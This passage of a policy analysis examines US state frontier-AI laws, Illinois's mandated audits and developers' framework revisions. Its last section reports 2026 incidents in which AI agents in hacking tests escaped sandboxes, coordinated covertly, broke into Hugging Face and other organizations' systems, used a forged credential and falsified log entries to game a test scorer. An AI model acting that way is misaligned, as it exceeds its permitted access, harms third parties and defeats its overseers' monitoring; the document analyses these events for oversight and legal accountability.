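Ansari also describes how a follower can catch up with a smaller training run. Its model can make up for some of the missing training by producing many answers and keeping the best, or by reasoning for longer before it answers. Part of the model's ability then comes from computing power used after training, which the states' threshold does not count.

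Duties that fall earlier are less affected. The transparency report is due by the day of release, and developers normally submit summaries of internal risk every three months, an interval shorter than either estimate of the lag. Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, so a state that read these summaries closely could have more warning than the public figures suggest.

### Would stricter rules push developers out?

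A common objection to state regulation is that it will drive AI development elsewhere. When California was debating SB 1047 in August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned in a letter to Wiener that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Tech.co's *California AI Bill Places New Requirements on Top Companies* counted 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies in California when Newsom signed SB 53. The state could therefore lose a lot, but those companies had also chosen to stay in a heavily regulated and expensive place. No major developer is known to have left because of SB 53, although the law is too light to be a good test of whether regulation drives developers away.

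A developer could move to another state fairly easily. Its chips are often in another state already. OpenAI's best-known data center, for example, is in Abilene, Texas. A developer that moved its managers to Austin would weaken California's claim to regulate how it writes its framework, but the move would help it much less against New York's rules.

Moving abroad is a larger step, and most of what a developer needs is in the United States. A 2025 study of AI supercomputers by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in its dataset and China had 15 percent. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that the share of leading AI researchers working at American institutions fell from 59 percent in 2019 to 42 percent in 2022, when 28 percent worked at Chinese ones. Many of the researchers in the United States were born abroad and could leave.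 Customers are more scattered. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that the United States accounted for about a fifth of the use of its Claude models, more than any other country.

The Gulf may be the best place for a developer to relocate, since G42 is building a very large data center campus in Abu Dhabi with the US government's approval. But the chips reach the Gulf under US export rules, and the US government, which barred foreigners from two models in June, could well object to a leading developer taking its weights overseas. Moving would therefore burden a company far more than the modest requirement to publish a framework.

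The objection is stronger when the rules are stricter. A state that banned the release of certain models, or delayed each release by a year, would give developers a real reason to leave and give foreign competitors time to take their customers. Two of Bradford's conditions therefore conflict, because a stricter law would change more elsewhere if it spread, but would also give more companies a reason to avoid it.

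### The case for watching the leaders anyway

Supporters of state laws can accept all of this and still defend them as a source of early warning. New dangers tend to appear first in the most capable models, which only a few companies, mostly in California, build. If a leading developer reports that its model can do something alarming, everyone else has some months to prepare before an open-weight model can do it too. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, which, according to CSIS, could find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks, software companies had roughly that long to repair the flaws before a freely available model could find them.

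Whether slowing the leading developers helps depends on how their followers keep up. Some learn from the leaders' models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, and a follower that depends on such outputs has to wait for the leader to release a model. A follower that makes its own discoveries can keep advancing while the leader pauses. If it is four months behind and the leader pauses for three, the gap shrinks to one month, and the company catching up may be less careful than the one that paused.

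The three state laws don't require anyone to slow down, so their value abroad comes mainly from the information developers report, and depends on whether that information is shared. SB 53 allows California to share incident reports with the federal government but doesn't require it to, and the law has no provision for warning other countries, where most users of these models live.

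## What does a state-mandated audit examine?

From January 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year. The auditor will check whether the developer has followed the state's law and its own frontier AI framework. Illinois is the first state to require this, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent requirement in the laws of California or New York. California passed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one.

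Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) accurately describes the audit as a step from transparency to independent verification, though the auditor mostly verifies whether a company kept its own promises.

### The Illinois audit, step by step

The bill that the Illinois General Assembly sent to the governor calls for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", as did the earlier engrossed version. That is Section 10, which contains the duties on the framework, the transparency report, misleading statements and summaries of risk from internal use. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in Section 15, and the whistleblower rules are also in a later section. An auditor could therefore find a developer compliant in a year when it failed to report an incident to the state, unless that failure also violated the incident-response procedures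 in the developer's framework.

The Illinois legislature expected more of a federal audit than of the one it mandated. Under Section 17, developers can follow a federal rule instead of the Illinois act only if that rule requires audits of both risk assessment and incident reporting.

A developer must retain its first auditor by January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

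The developer chooses the auditor and does not need the state's approval. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. It must also follow generally accepted auditing standards, a term from accounting. Those standards cover how to plan the work and gather evidence, but not how to judge a test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

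Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the results. An auditor that owned shares in the developer would clearly be ineligible, but the act does not specify whether earning consulting fees from the developer also counts as a financial interest.

The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits make sense for documents that a thief or a rival would want, but they could make it hard to compare thousands of pages of records. The act doesn't mention access to the model itself, so an auditor who wanted to test it would have to argue that the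 tests were necessary to check compliance. The act provides no quick way to settle the dispute if the developer refuses.

The auditor writes a report on whether the developer "substantially complied". The report must describe any material deviations, explain them and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The auditor must list the people who took part, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe the methods and the kinds of information reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report.

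Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the state. It must keep the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. An unfavorable report does not automatically lead to a fine, because only the attorney general can sue and would have to prove that the developer broke the law.

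### A check of compliance, not of safety

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to add safeguards if the model scores above 80 percent. The auditor can check whether the company ran the test, recorded the score and added the safeguards when required. The company has complied even if the test was too easy to reveal anything or the 80 percent threshold was reckless. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire a licensed organization to judge whether their safeguards were adequate, but Illinois has no such requirement.

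Anthropic's record from 2024 shows that the lapses a compliance audit catches most easily may not be the ones that matter most for safety. After a year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main public safety policy, the company disclosed several lapses, which it still lists on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It had missed a three-month deadline for one round of tests by three days. Some of its tests had also omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as generating many answers and keeping the best. A compliance auditor would quickly find the missed deadline. The omitted techniques matter more for safety, because without them a company can underestimate its model, but leaving them out would count as a deviation only if the framework had promised them. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk and then extended the deadline to six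 months.

The Illinois auditor does have one way to examine the substance, because the audit covers Section 10, which includes a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer announced that its model could not plan a cyberattack and its internal test logs showed that it could, the auditor would have to report it. The exception for reasonable, good-faith statements could still protect a developer that sincerely relied on a poor test.

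Checking compliance is still useful. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, it had only public documents to work from. An auditor could have read the company's records of how it judged the model's autonomy and checked whether staff interpreted the disputed sentence the same way before the release as OpenAI did after the complaint.

### When a developer rewrites its own standard

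A developer can also change the framework that the auditor checks. Anthropic is the best-documented case of a company withdrawing a major commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed the company to pause if it could not meet that standard.

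Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic replaced the old requirements with roadmaps that set safety goals and reports that estimate the risk from its deployed models. In April it added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Unlike a promise to pause, that freedom gives an auditor nothing to check, because the company complies whether or not it pauses.

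The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A commenter on the post's LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic staff had never described the policy as conditional on what other companies did, and called the change "massive". A company that could never revise its framework would soon be following outdated rules, but if it can revise any promise, an audit can hold it only to the promises it still wants to keep.

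Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, and the company has a separate framework for California's law. An Illinois auditor would probably start with whichever document Anthropic designates as its framework under the Illinois act. But Illinois would let the company change that document too, if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A developer's framework for 2028 might include a promise to pause. If the company trains a dangerous model in May without the promised safeguards, the auditor must report a deviation. If it instead deletes the promise in June, publishes its reasons and trains the same model in August, the auditor has nothing to report. The act does not specify which version applies between the deletion and the publication, so training the model in those weeks would be harder to judge.

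Frequent revisions also complicate the auditor's work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, was the company's fifth version in less than five months. One of the five revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. If a legally binding framework changed as often, the auditor would have to work out which rules had applied to each model on each date.

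The publication rule at least gives the auditor something definite to check. Zhu found no published explanation for xAI's June 2026 revision. Under the Illinois act, an auditor would have to ask the company for one and, if none existed, report the omission.

### Risks from internal use

A developer's staff often use a new model for months before anyone else can. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that audits should cover this period because a model can cause harm without ever reaching a customer. It defines a frontier AI audit as an outside check of a developer's safety and security claims and practices, based on deep access to confidential information.

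All three states require developers' frameworks to cover internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A developer must describe the review it conducts before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but the laws don't define that word. It is unclear, for example, whether a model that ten engineers use all day to write training code would qualify.

These provisions require a developer to have a method and follow it. They don't forbid the developer from using a model that has circumvented oversight. If a framework requires staff to review the model's activity logs every week and to suspend the model after any attempt to disable monitoring, an auditor can check whether they did both. But if it only requires staff to "consider appropriate action", almost any response complies.

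The regular summaries of internal risk that developers send to the state may have gaps too. The Illinois duty applies to "any assessment", so a company that made no assessment in a given quarter could argue that it had nothing to summarize. Within the state government, only staff with a specific need to know are allowed to see the summaries.

The audit adds the most here because the duty to send the summaries is in Section 10. The auditor can compare the full assessment with the summary the state received and check whether the company omitted an alarming result. In California and New York, no one outside the company has a legal duty to make that comparison.

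### Auditing a company in another state or country

Illinois has no well-known frontier developer, so the auditors it requires will mostly work elsewhere. This is easier for private auditors than it would be for state inspectors, because the developer hires them and lets them into its offices in San Francisco or London. Illinois therefore needs no power to search those offices.

The same arrangement makes the auditor dependent on the developer, because the auditor cannot subpoena records or witnesses. Under the act, affiliates' revenue counts toward whether a company is a large developer, but only the developer itself has the audit duty. A sister company in London that ran the safety tests, or a cloud company that kept the security logs, would have no duty of its own to cooperate. The auditor could argue that the records were reasonably necessary and that the developer had to obtain them.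 European privacy law might still restrict what a London office could share about its employees.

States cannot compel access to some records. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, a federal agency, to test what its models know about nuclear weapons. An auditor without a security clearance could not read classified results from such tests, and Illinois cannot order the federal government to release them.

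The state sees less than the auditor. It receives the redacted report, and if the state asks for access to the auditor's report, the developer may redact that on the same grounds as its published documents, including national security. The act exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from public-records requests, so legislators evidently thought the state might obtain one, perhaps through a lawsuit. But the attorney general would have to decide whether to sue without having read the parts the developer withheld.

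Financial regulators have faced a similar problem. For more than a decade, China prevented American inspectors from fully examining the work of audit firms there. China gave them access in 2022, after Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. Illinois can fine a developer that refuses an audit, but the act does not bar the developer's models from the state.

### California's rules for auditors

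Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary mark of quality. By January 1, 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set out how an auditor can apply to become an "independent verification organization", a body with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must consider the applicant's technical staff, independence and methods. It will also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

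The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no developer has to hire one of these organizations or undergo an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

Earlier versions of the bill went further. Private bodies would have certified AI models, and certification would have given developers a defense against lawsuits, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Legislators weakened the defense to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and later removed the presumption. A later version would have set up a state commission to write minimum compliance standards and "advanced safety standards", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law includes neither the commission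 nor the standards.

A changed definition also moved SB 813 closer to the Illinois approach. An earlier draft defined a covered audit as a check of whether an AI system met the minimum safety, reliability or security requirements of state law. The enacted version defines it as a check of the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it the first AI safety law of its kind in the nation, but the law leaves developers to decide whether to seek an audit.

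AB 1405 sets mandatory rules for auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering with the agency. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids auditors from evaluating their own work, such as a safety process they designed for the same client. Auditors must disclose in their reports any important gaps in the evidence or access they had, and must keep their records for ten years. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards are exempt from some of the rules.

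Legislators also softened AB 1405. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final version bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an estimate that an earlier version of the program would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run.

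Since California does not require frontier developers to be audited, the registry will at first matter mainly for voluntary audits. It might also affect an auditor in San Francisco who checks a company's compliance with Illinois law, although "state law" in a California statute probably means California law, and AB 1405 says it does not impede audits required by statutes that took effect earlier.

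### How much assurance does Illinois require?

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion with very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to show how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1 matches the best outside assessments of AI today. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system.
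- AAL-2 gives the auditor more confidential information and less need to trust the company's statements. It also covers risks across the whole company.
- AAL-3 would take fewer of the company's claims for granted, but auditors do not yet have the techniques or the organizations to do it.
- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

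They recommend that audits of frontier AI start at AAL-1, and that the most advanced developers aim to reach AAL-2 soon.

The Illinois act doesn't specify a level. Its audit resembles AAL-2 in breadth, because the auditor sees confidential documents and assesses controls across the company. But an auditor could probably satisfy the act by reading what the developer supplied and interviewing its staff, without testing a model. The legal minimum is therefore closer to AAL-1 in how much it lets the auditor trust the company. An auditor could do more if the developer agreed that the extra access was necessary.

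A higher level would not remove the main limitation of the Illinois audit. Assurance levels measure how sure the auditor is, so an AAL-4 audit of compliance alone could establish beyond doubt that a company had followed a weak framework. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors compare a developer's practices with the best in the industry and choose their own criteria. Their proposal is stricter than either state's law in several other respects:

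| | Illinois audit | California AB 1405 | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of auditors | None | Registration from 2029 | Accreditation, with a body that oversees auditors |
| Financial ties | No financial interest in either direction | No interest likely to impair independence | Mandatory disclosure, and a search for other ways to pay auditors |
| Moving between auditor and developer | No specific rule | No job talks during the audit; 12-month wait for former employees who worked on its subject | Waiting periods in both directions |
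| Timing | Yearly | No audit required | Regular reviews, extra reviews after major changes, and automated monitoring |
| Full report goes to | The developer | The developer | The board, executives and, in some cases, regulators |

*Frontier AI Auditing* has several contributors who work for organizations that assess AI systems and could gain business if audits became common. That interest is a reason to look at how audits have worked in other industries, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

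### What finance and aviation suggest

Public companies in the United States have had to publish audited accounts since the 1930s. Investors can't inspect a company's books themselves, so they rely on auditors. Airlines have had a similar system since 2003, when the International Air Transport Association, the industry's trade body, began a program in which outside auditors check an airline's procedures against a common list of standards. The association reports lower accident rates among the airlines that pass, though careful airlines may also be more willing to take part.

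Audits have failed badly when auditors had reasons to please their clients. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Illinois has no such body, and its act does not explicitly ban auditors from consulting for their clients.

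Even inspected auditors make serious mistakes. In 2023 the oversight board's staff found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46 percent of the audits the staff reviewed, many of which were chosen because they were riskier. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020, after €1.9 billion that was supposed to be in Asian bank accounts turned out not to exist. For years its auditor, EY, had accepted documents from third parties instead of getting confirmation directly from a bank in Singapore. An auditor who assesses an AI developer by reading only the test results it supplies could be misled in the same way.

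The Boeing 737 MAX is the closest parallel to an AI model that passes a compliance audit and is still dangerous. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing and the agency both told congressional investigators that the certification had complied with the rules. Those rules contain detailed technical requirements that engineers have refined over decades. If a plane could meet them and still have a fatal flaw, an AI developer's compliance with a framework it wrote for itself is much weaker evidence of safety.

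Changing who chooses and pays the auditor can make audits more accurate. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment published in 2013. Normally each factory hired its own auditor, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

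Illinois has developers choose and pay their own auditors, an arrangement that worked poorly in Gujarat. A developer can't reduce an auditor's fee because of an unfavorable report, but it can hire a different firm the next year. The state could instead assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a fund that developers finance, but it would need to amend the act.

### Who is qualified to do the work?

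Brundage and colleagues say that one of the most urgent challenges is to increase the number of audit providers quickly without lowering quality. There will be few audits, since only a few companies train frontier models, but the Illinois duty begins on the same day for all of them. If ten developers each needed a team of ten specialists in January 2028, the auditors would have to find a hundred people who understand frontier models and do not work for the companies that build them. Those companies are competing to hire the same people.

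Large accounting firms have enough staff and know how to audit, but they have less experience with AI safety and may have business ties to developers. In 2024, for example, PwC agreed to become the first reseller of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large companies. If PwC audited OpenAI, a court might have to decide whether income from those sales was a financial interest in OpenAI. Small research groups that test models understand the technology but may never have audited a company's internal controls, and some depend on developers for free access to models.

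Brundage and colleagues suggest that such organizations work together, with one providing AI expertise and another providing auditing experience. The Illinois act seems to allow this, because an auditor may contract with outside experts.

Stricter independence rules would make the shortage worse at first. Former employees are often the people who best know where a developer's records are and which of its tests its engineers distrust. AB 1405 bars many of them from auditing their old company for a year, while Illinois would let them start the day after they left if they had sold their shares.

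## Would the state laws have caught the incidents of 2026?

The state laws probably would not have required developers to report any of the best-known AI incidents of 2026. In these incidents, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organizations' computer systems, which nobody had told them to attack. No one is known to have died or been injured, so the developers had to report only if a model had deceived its own developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue that this happened in one case, the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. Only California's law was in force, but the New York and Illinois laws define a critical safety incident in the same words.

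### What the models did

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public, and the other was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. It ran them as agents, which work through a task on their own, and switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to stay in sandboxes, which are isolated test environments with no open internet connection. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began reaching the internet on July 8. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They gained administrator access to one group of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

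Three outside researchers later studied the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.

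Anthropic's incidents began with human error. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at the company, described them to California legislators on August 10, in a hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). An outside partner that ran hacking tests for Anthropic had left an internet connection open, but the Claude models were told in their instructions that they had none. In three cases, models got into the systems of real organizations with names that closely resembled those of the test targets. Anthropic found the cases when it later reviewed about 141,000 test logs.

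In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified Australia on September 10.

Meta later disclosed that one of its systems had also gained unauthorized access to another business, and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, cited a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May.

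### Three kinds of incident that require harm

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialized. On the known facts, none of these three kinds covers the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic's three breaches or the Medicare case. OpenAI's agents were outside the company's control for several days, but they are not known to have injured anyone. Reading a patient's files isn't a bodily injury, though it may be a serious invasion of privacy. No public estimate puts the damage from any of these incidents near $1 billion.

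California's legislators chose this result. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, records an amendment that limited "certain categories" of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The analysis does not name the categories, but they were probably theft of model weights and loss of control, since both now count only if they cause death or bodily injury.

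Without the injury requirement, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that the Hugging Face break-in was not a loss of control. Anthropic would have had a better argument, because its models used a connection that people had left open. The federal FRONTIER Act, which does not require an injury, would probably have covered the OpenAI case.

California officials have sometimes described the reporting threshold as even higher than it is. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that loss of control had to threaten 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Those figures come from the definition of catastrophic risk. A loss of control that causes one injury is reportable. The background paper for the hearing, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), mentions only incidents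 that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It omits deception, the one ground on which OpenAI might have had to report.

### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

The deception clause covers an incident only if the deception subverts the developer's controls or monitoring, occurs outside a test designed to provoke it, and materially increases catastrophic risk. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applied this test soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in and concluded that it was "far from clear" whether the incident qualified.

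They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, because the agents had tried to pass its test by forbidden means. But the agents might have just used every tool available, and at that point nobody outside the company could say whether they had tried to hide what they had done.

In the investigation published in August, at least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the records contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. When the agents explained their reasoning, they wanted to fool the test's automated scorer, not a person.

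OpenAI could argue from this that the agents were cheating on a test, not trying to subvert the company's oversight. A state could reply that the scorer was part of OpenAI's test, and that a false record misleads any employee who reads it, whatever the agent intended. The state's position has two weaknesses. The clause covers deception used "to subvert" controls or monitoring, and a court might read those words as requiring that purpose. The agents were also trying to defeat a safeguard that did not exist, because the scorer did not check their records in the way they expected.

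The agents clearly subverted OpenAI's controls when they escaped from their sandboxes, but they did so mainly by exploiting software flaws, and it is debatable whether that counts as deception. In late June some agents had used a forged credential to take over an internal system. That looks more like deception, though it fooled a program and not the company's staff.

Lawyers also disagree about the exception for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the text, because the law excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behavior, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. OpenAI could answer that a company that asks a model to hack and turns off its safeguards is inviting it to get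 around any obstacle.

The last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. A state would point out that hundreds of agents had worked together, without human direction, to break into a company's live systems. It would add that the next target could be a hospital or a power grid, and that the definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes cyberattacks without human oversight. Arnold and Llerena thought that an incident with limited financial damage and no injuries fell far short of a catastrophe. They also noted that most improvements in a model's abilities increase its potential to do harm.

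The wording also makes the state's case harder because the deception itself must demonstrate the increased risk. The agents' most alarming act was breaking into Hugging Face, but their clearest deception was a small number of false entries in test records. A court might find the clause satisfied if it considered the whole episode, but almost certainly would not if it considered only the false entries.

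The clause fits Anthropic's incidents poorly. Guru testified that Claude "did not break out of a sandbox", and nothing in her account suggests that the models hid anything from Anthropic. She said at one point that the models believed they were still in an exercise, and at another that Claude had realized it had internet access. Knowingly attacking a real organization would be a serious failure, but it would not amount to deceiving Anthropic. She also said that one of the models was not a frontier model, and California encourages but does not require reports about such models.

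For the Medicare case, the answer depends on whether the agent concealed its actions from OpenAI; misleading the portal's operator would not count. OpenAI took about two months to discover the access, but weak monitoring could explain that delay as easily as concealment.

### When the deadlines would have run out

OpenAI realized on July 20 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the law covered the incident, a report would have been due by July 23 under a 72-hour rule, and by August 4 under California's 15-day rule. OpenAI announced its role on July 21, so it could easily have met either deadline.

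But OpenAI had earlier warnings. In May, agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages, and some reached the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in a hacking test. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' activity put the store out of service on July 4, and the next day responders found that it had been compromised at administrator level. OpenAI took it offline, made some repairs and restarted the hacking tests on July 7.

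Each warning would have had its own deadlines if it had been a reportable incident:

| What OpenAI's staff found | Date | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents using the internet without permission | About May 26 | May 29 | June 10 |
| Suspicious activity by agents in a hacking test | June 27 | June 30 | July 12 |
| An administrator-level takeover of an internal system | July 5 | July 8 | July 20 |
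| The link between OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | July 20 | July 23 | August 4 |

The difference between the two rules matters most for the takeover discovered on July 5. A report filed within 72 hours would have reached a state agency three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began, while one filed on California's last permitted day would have arrived a week after the break-in ended.

The takeover harmed nobody, so it too would have been reportable only under the deception clause. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand at the time how significant the agents' message board was. That might help OpenAI under California's rule, where the deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, but less under the reasonable-belief standard in New York and Illinois. Courts generally treat what employees learn in their jobs as known to their employer.

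Anthropic began its review after OpenAI's announcement of July 21 and published the results on July 30. It therefore disclosed the breaches at most nine days after finding the first one, well within 15 days. It would have met a 72-hour deadline only if it found them on July 27 or later.

In the Medicare case, a state reporting deadline would have started only when OpenAI discovered the incident in August, two months after it happened. OpenAI notified Australia at least ten days after the discovery, which would have been too late under a 72-hour rule. It would also have been too late under a 15-day rule if OpenAI discovered the incident before August 26.

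Even a report filed on time would have gone to a state agency, not to Australia. The three laws do not require a developer to tell an organization that its model has entered the organization's systems. A separate duty to alert an appropriate authority applies only when there is an imminent danger to life.

### Did anyone file a report in California?

Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, this question at the August hearing. Snow did not answer yes or no. He said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, and that OpenAI's case "did not meet the threshold". Earlier in the hearing, he had acknowledged that the state learned of the incidents through voluntary public disclosure.

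His answer suggests, but doesn't establish, that OpenAI had not filed a mandatory report about Hugging Face. A company could also have filed a report as a precaution. Cal OES has a secure portal for incident reports, and its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page says developers can submit them confidentially. Since California exempts these reports from public-records requests, the lack of news about one is only weak evidence that none was filed.

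Under SB 53, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, the office must publish anonymized and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed every year from January 1, 2027. With so few frontier developers, even a bare count would be informative, and a count of zero for 2026 would confirm that the law had missed the Hugging Face break-in. Illinois's first annual report is not due until January 2029.

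California would not have learned much from a mandatory report. The report must contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and, in California, whether the incident involved internal use. A company that isn't sure its incident qualifies would find it hard to give those reasons. In August, seven months after the law took effect, Snow's office was still writing its procedures for responding to extreme incidents.

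### How the facts came out

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the intrusion into its systems, on July 16, after detecting it and shutting it down. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* says that Hugging Face did not know then who was responsible and had reported the attack to law enforcement. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI was investigating a breach of its own network on July 20 when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already canceled them, and OpenAI realized that the two companies were dealing with the same incident.

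OpenAI's announcement then led Anthropic to check its own tests, and it found the three breaches. A confidential report to California might not have had this effect, because the law lets the state share incident reports with other parts of government but does not mention sharing them with other developers or the victims.

In August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the outside investigators published a 91-page analysis on the same day, according to Fortune (2026). The investigators, two from the research organization METR and one from Redwood Research, had spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand complete records of agents' work. OpenAI had first said that the agents were looking for answers to the test, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

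OpenAI set limits on this investigation. The researchers concentrated on July 7 to 13 and did not examine the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned fixes. The company could also remove nonpublic information from their report, although they said they had disclosed any removal important to their conclusions. They took no payment. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had barely addressed "OpenAI's organizational failures". Nobody outside the company has publicly explained why the tests continued after the June alert.

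METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such behavior, including whether particular training runs encouraged it. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, so the deadlines in the state laws would be too short for one. An initial notice followed by a fuller report would suit this kind of incident better. The laws allow a developer to amend its first report but don't require it to.

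Government investigators have used other laws. Mission Local reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation into the hack, and that members of Congress had demanded records from OpenAI with little success. A coalition of 15 states asked the company for an explanation (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama, one of those states, then opened its own investigation under its consumer protection law (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

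Neither Pennsylvania nor Alabama has a frontier AI law, but their attorneys general can still demand answers because consumer protection laws often let them investigate before anyone has proved a violation. Alabama may find it harder to win a case, since the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI had never offered to consumers.

Even if OpenAI had no incident to report, Bonta could examine whether it met its other duties under SB 53. If OpenAI promised in its published framework to respond to alerts like the one in June, failing to respond as promised could itself be a violation.

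### Should developers have to report near misses?

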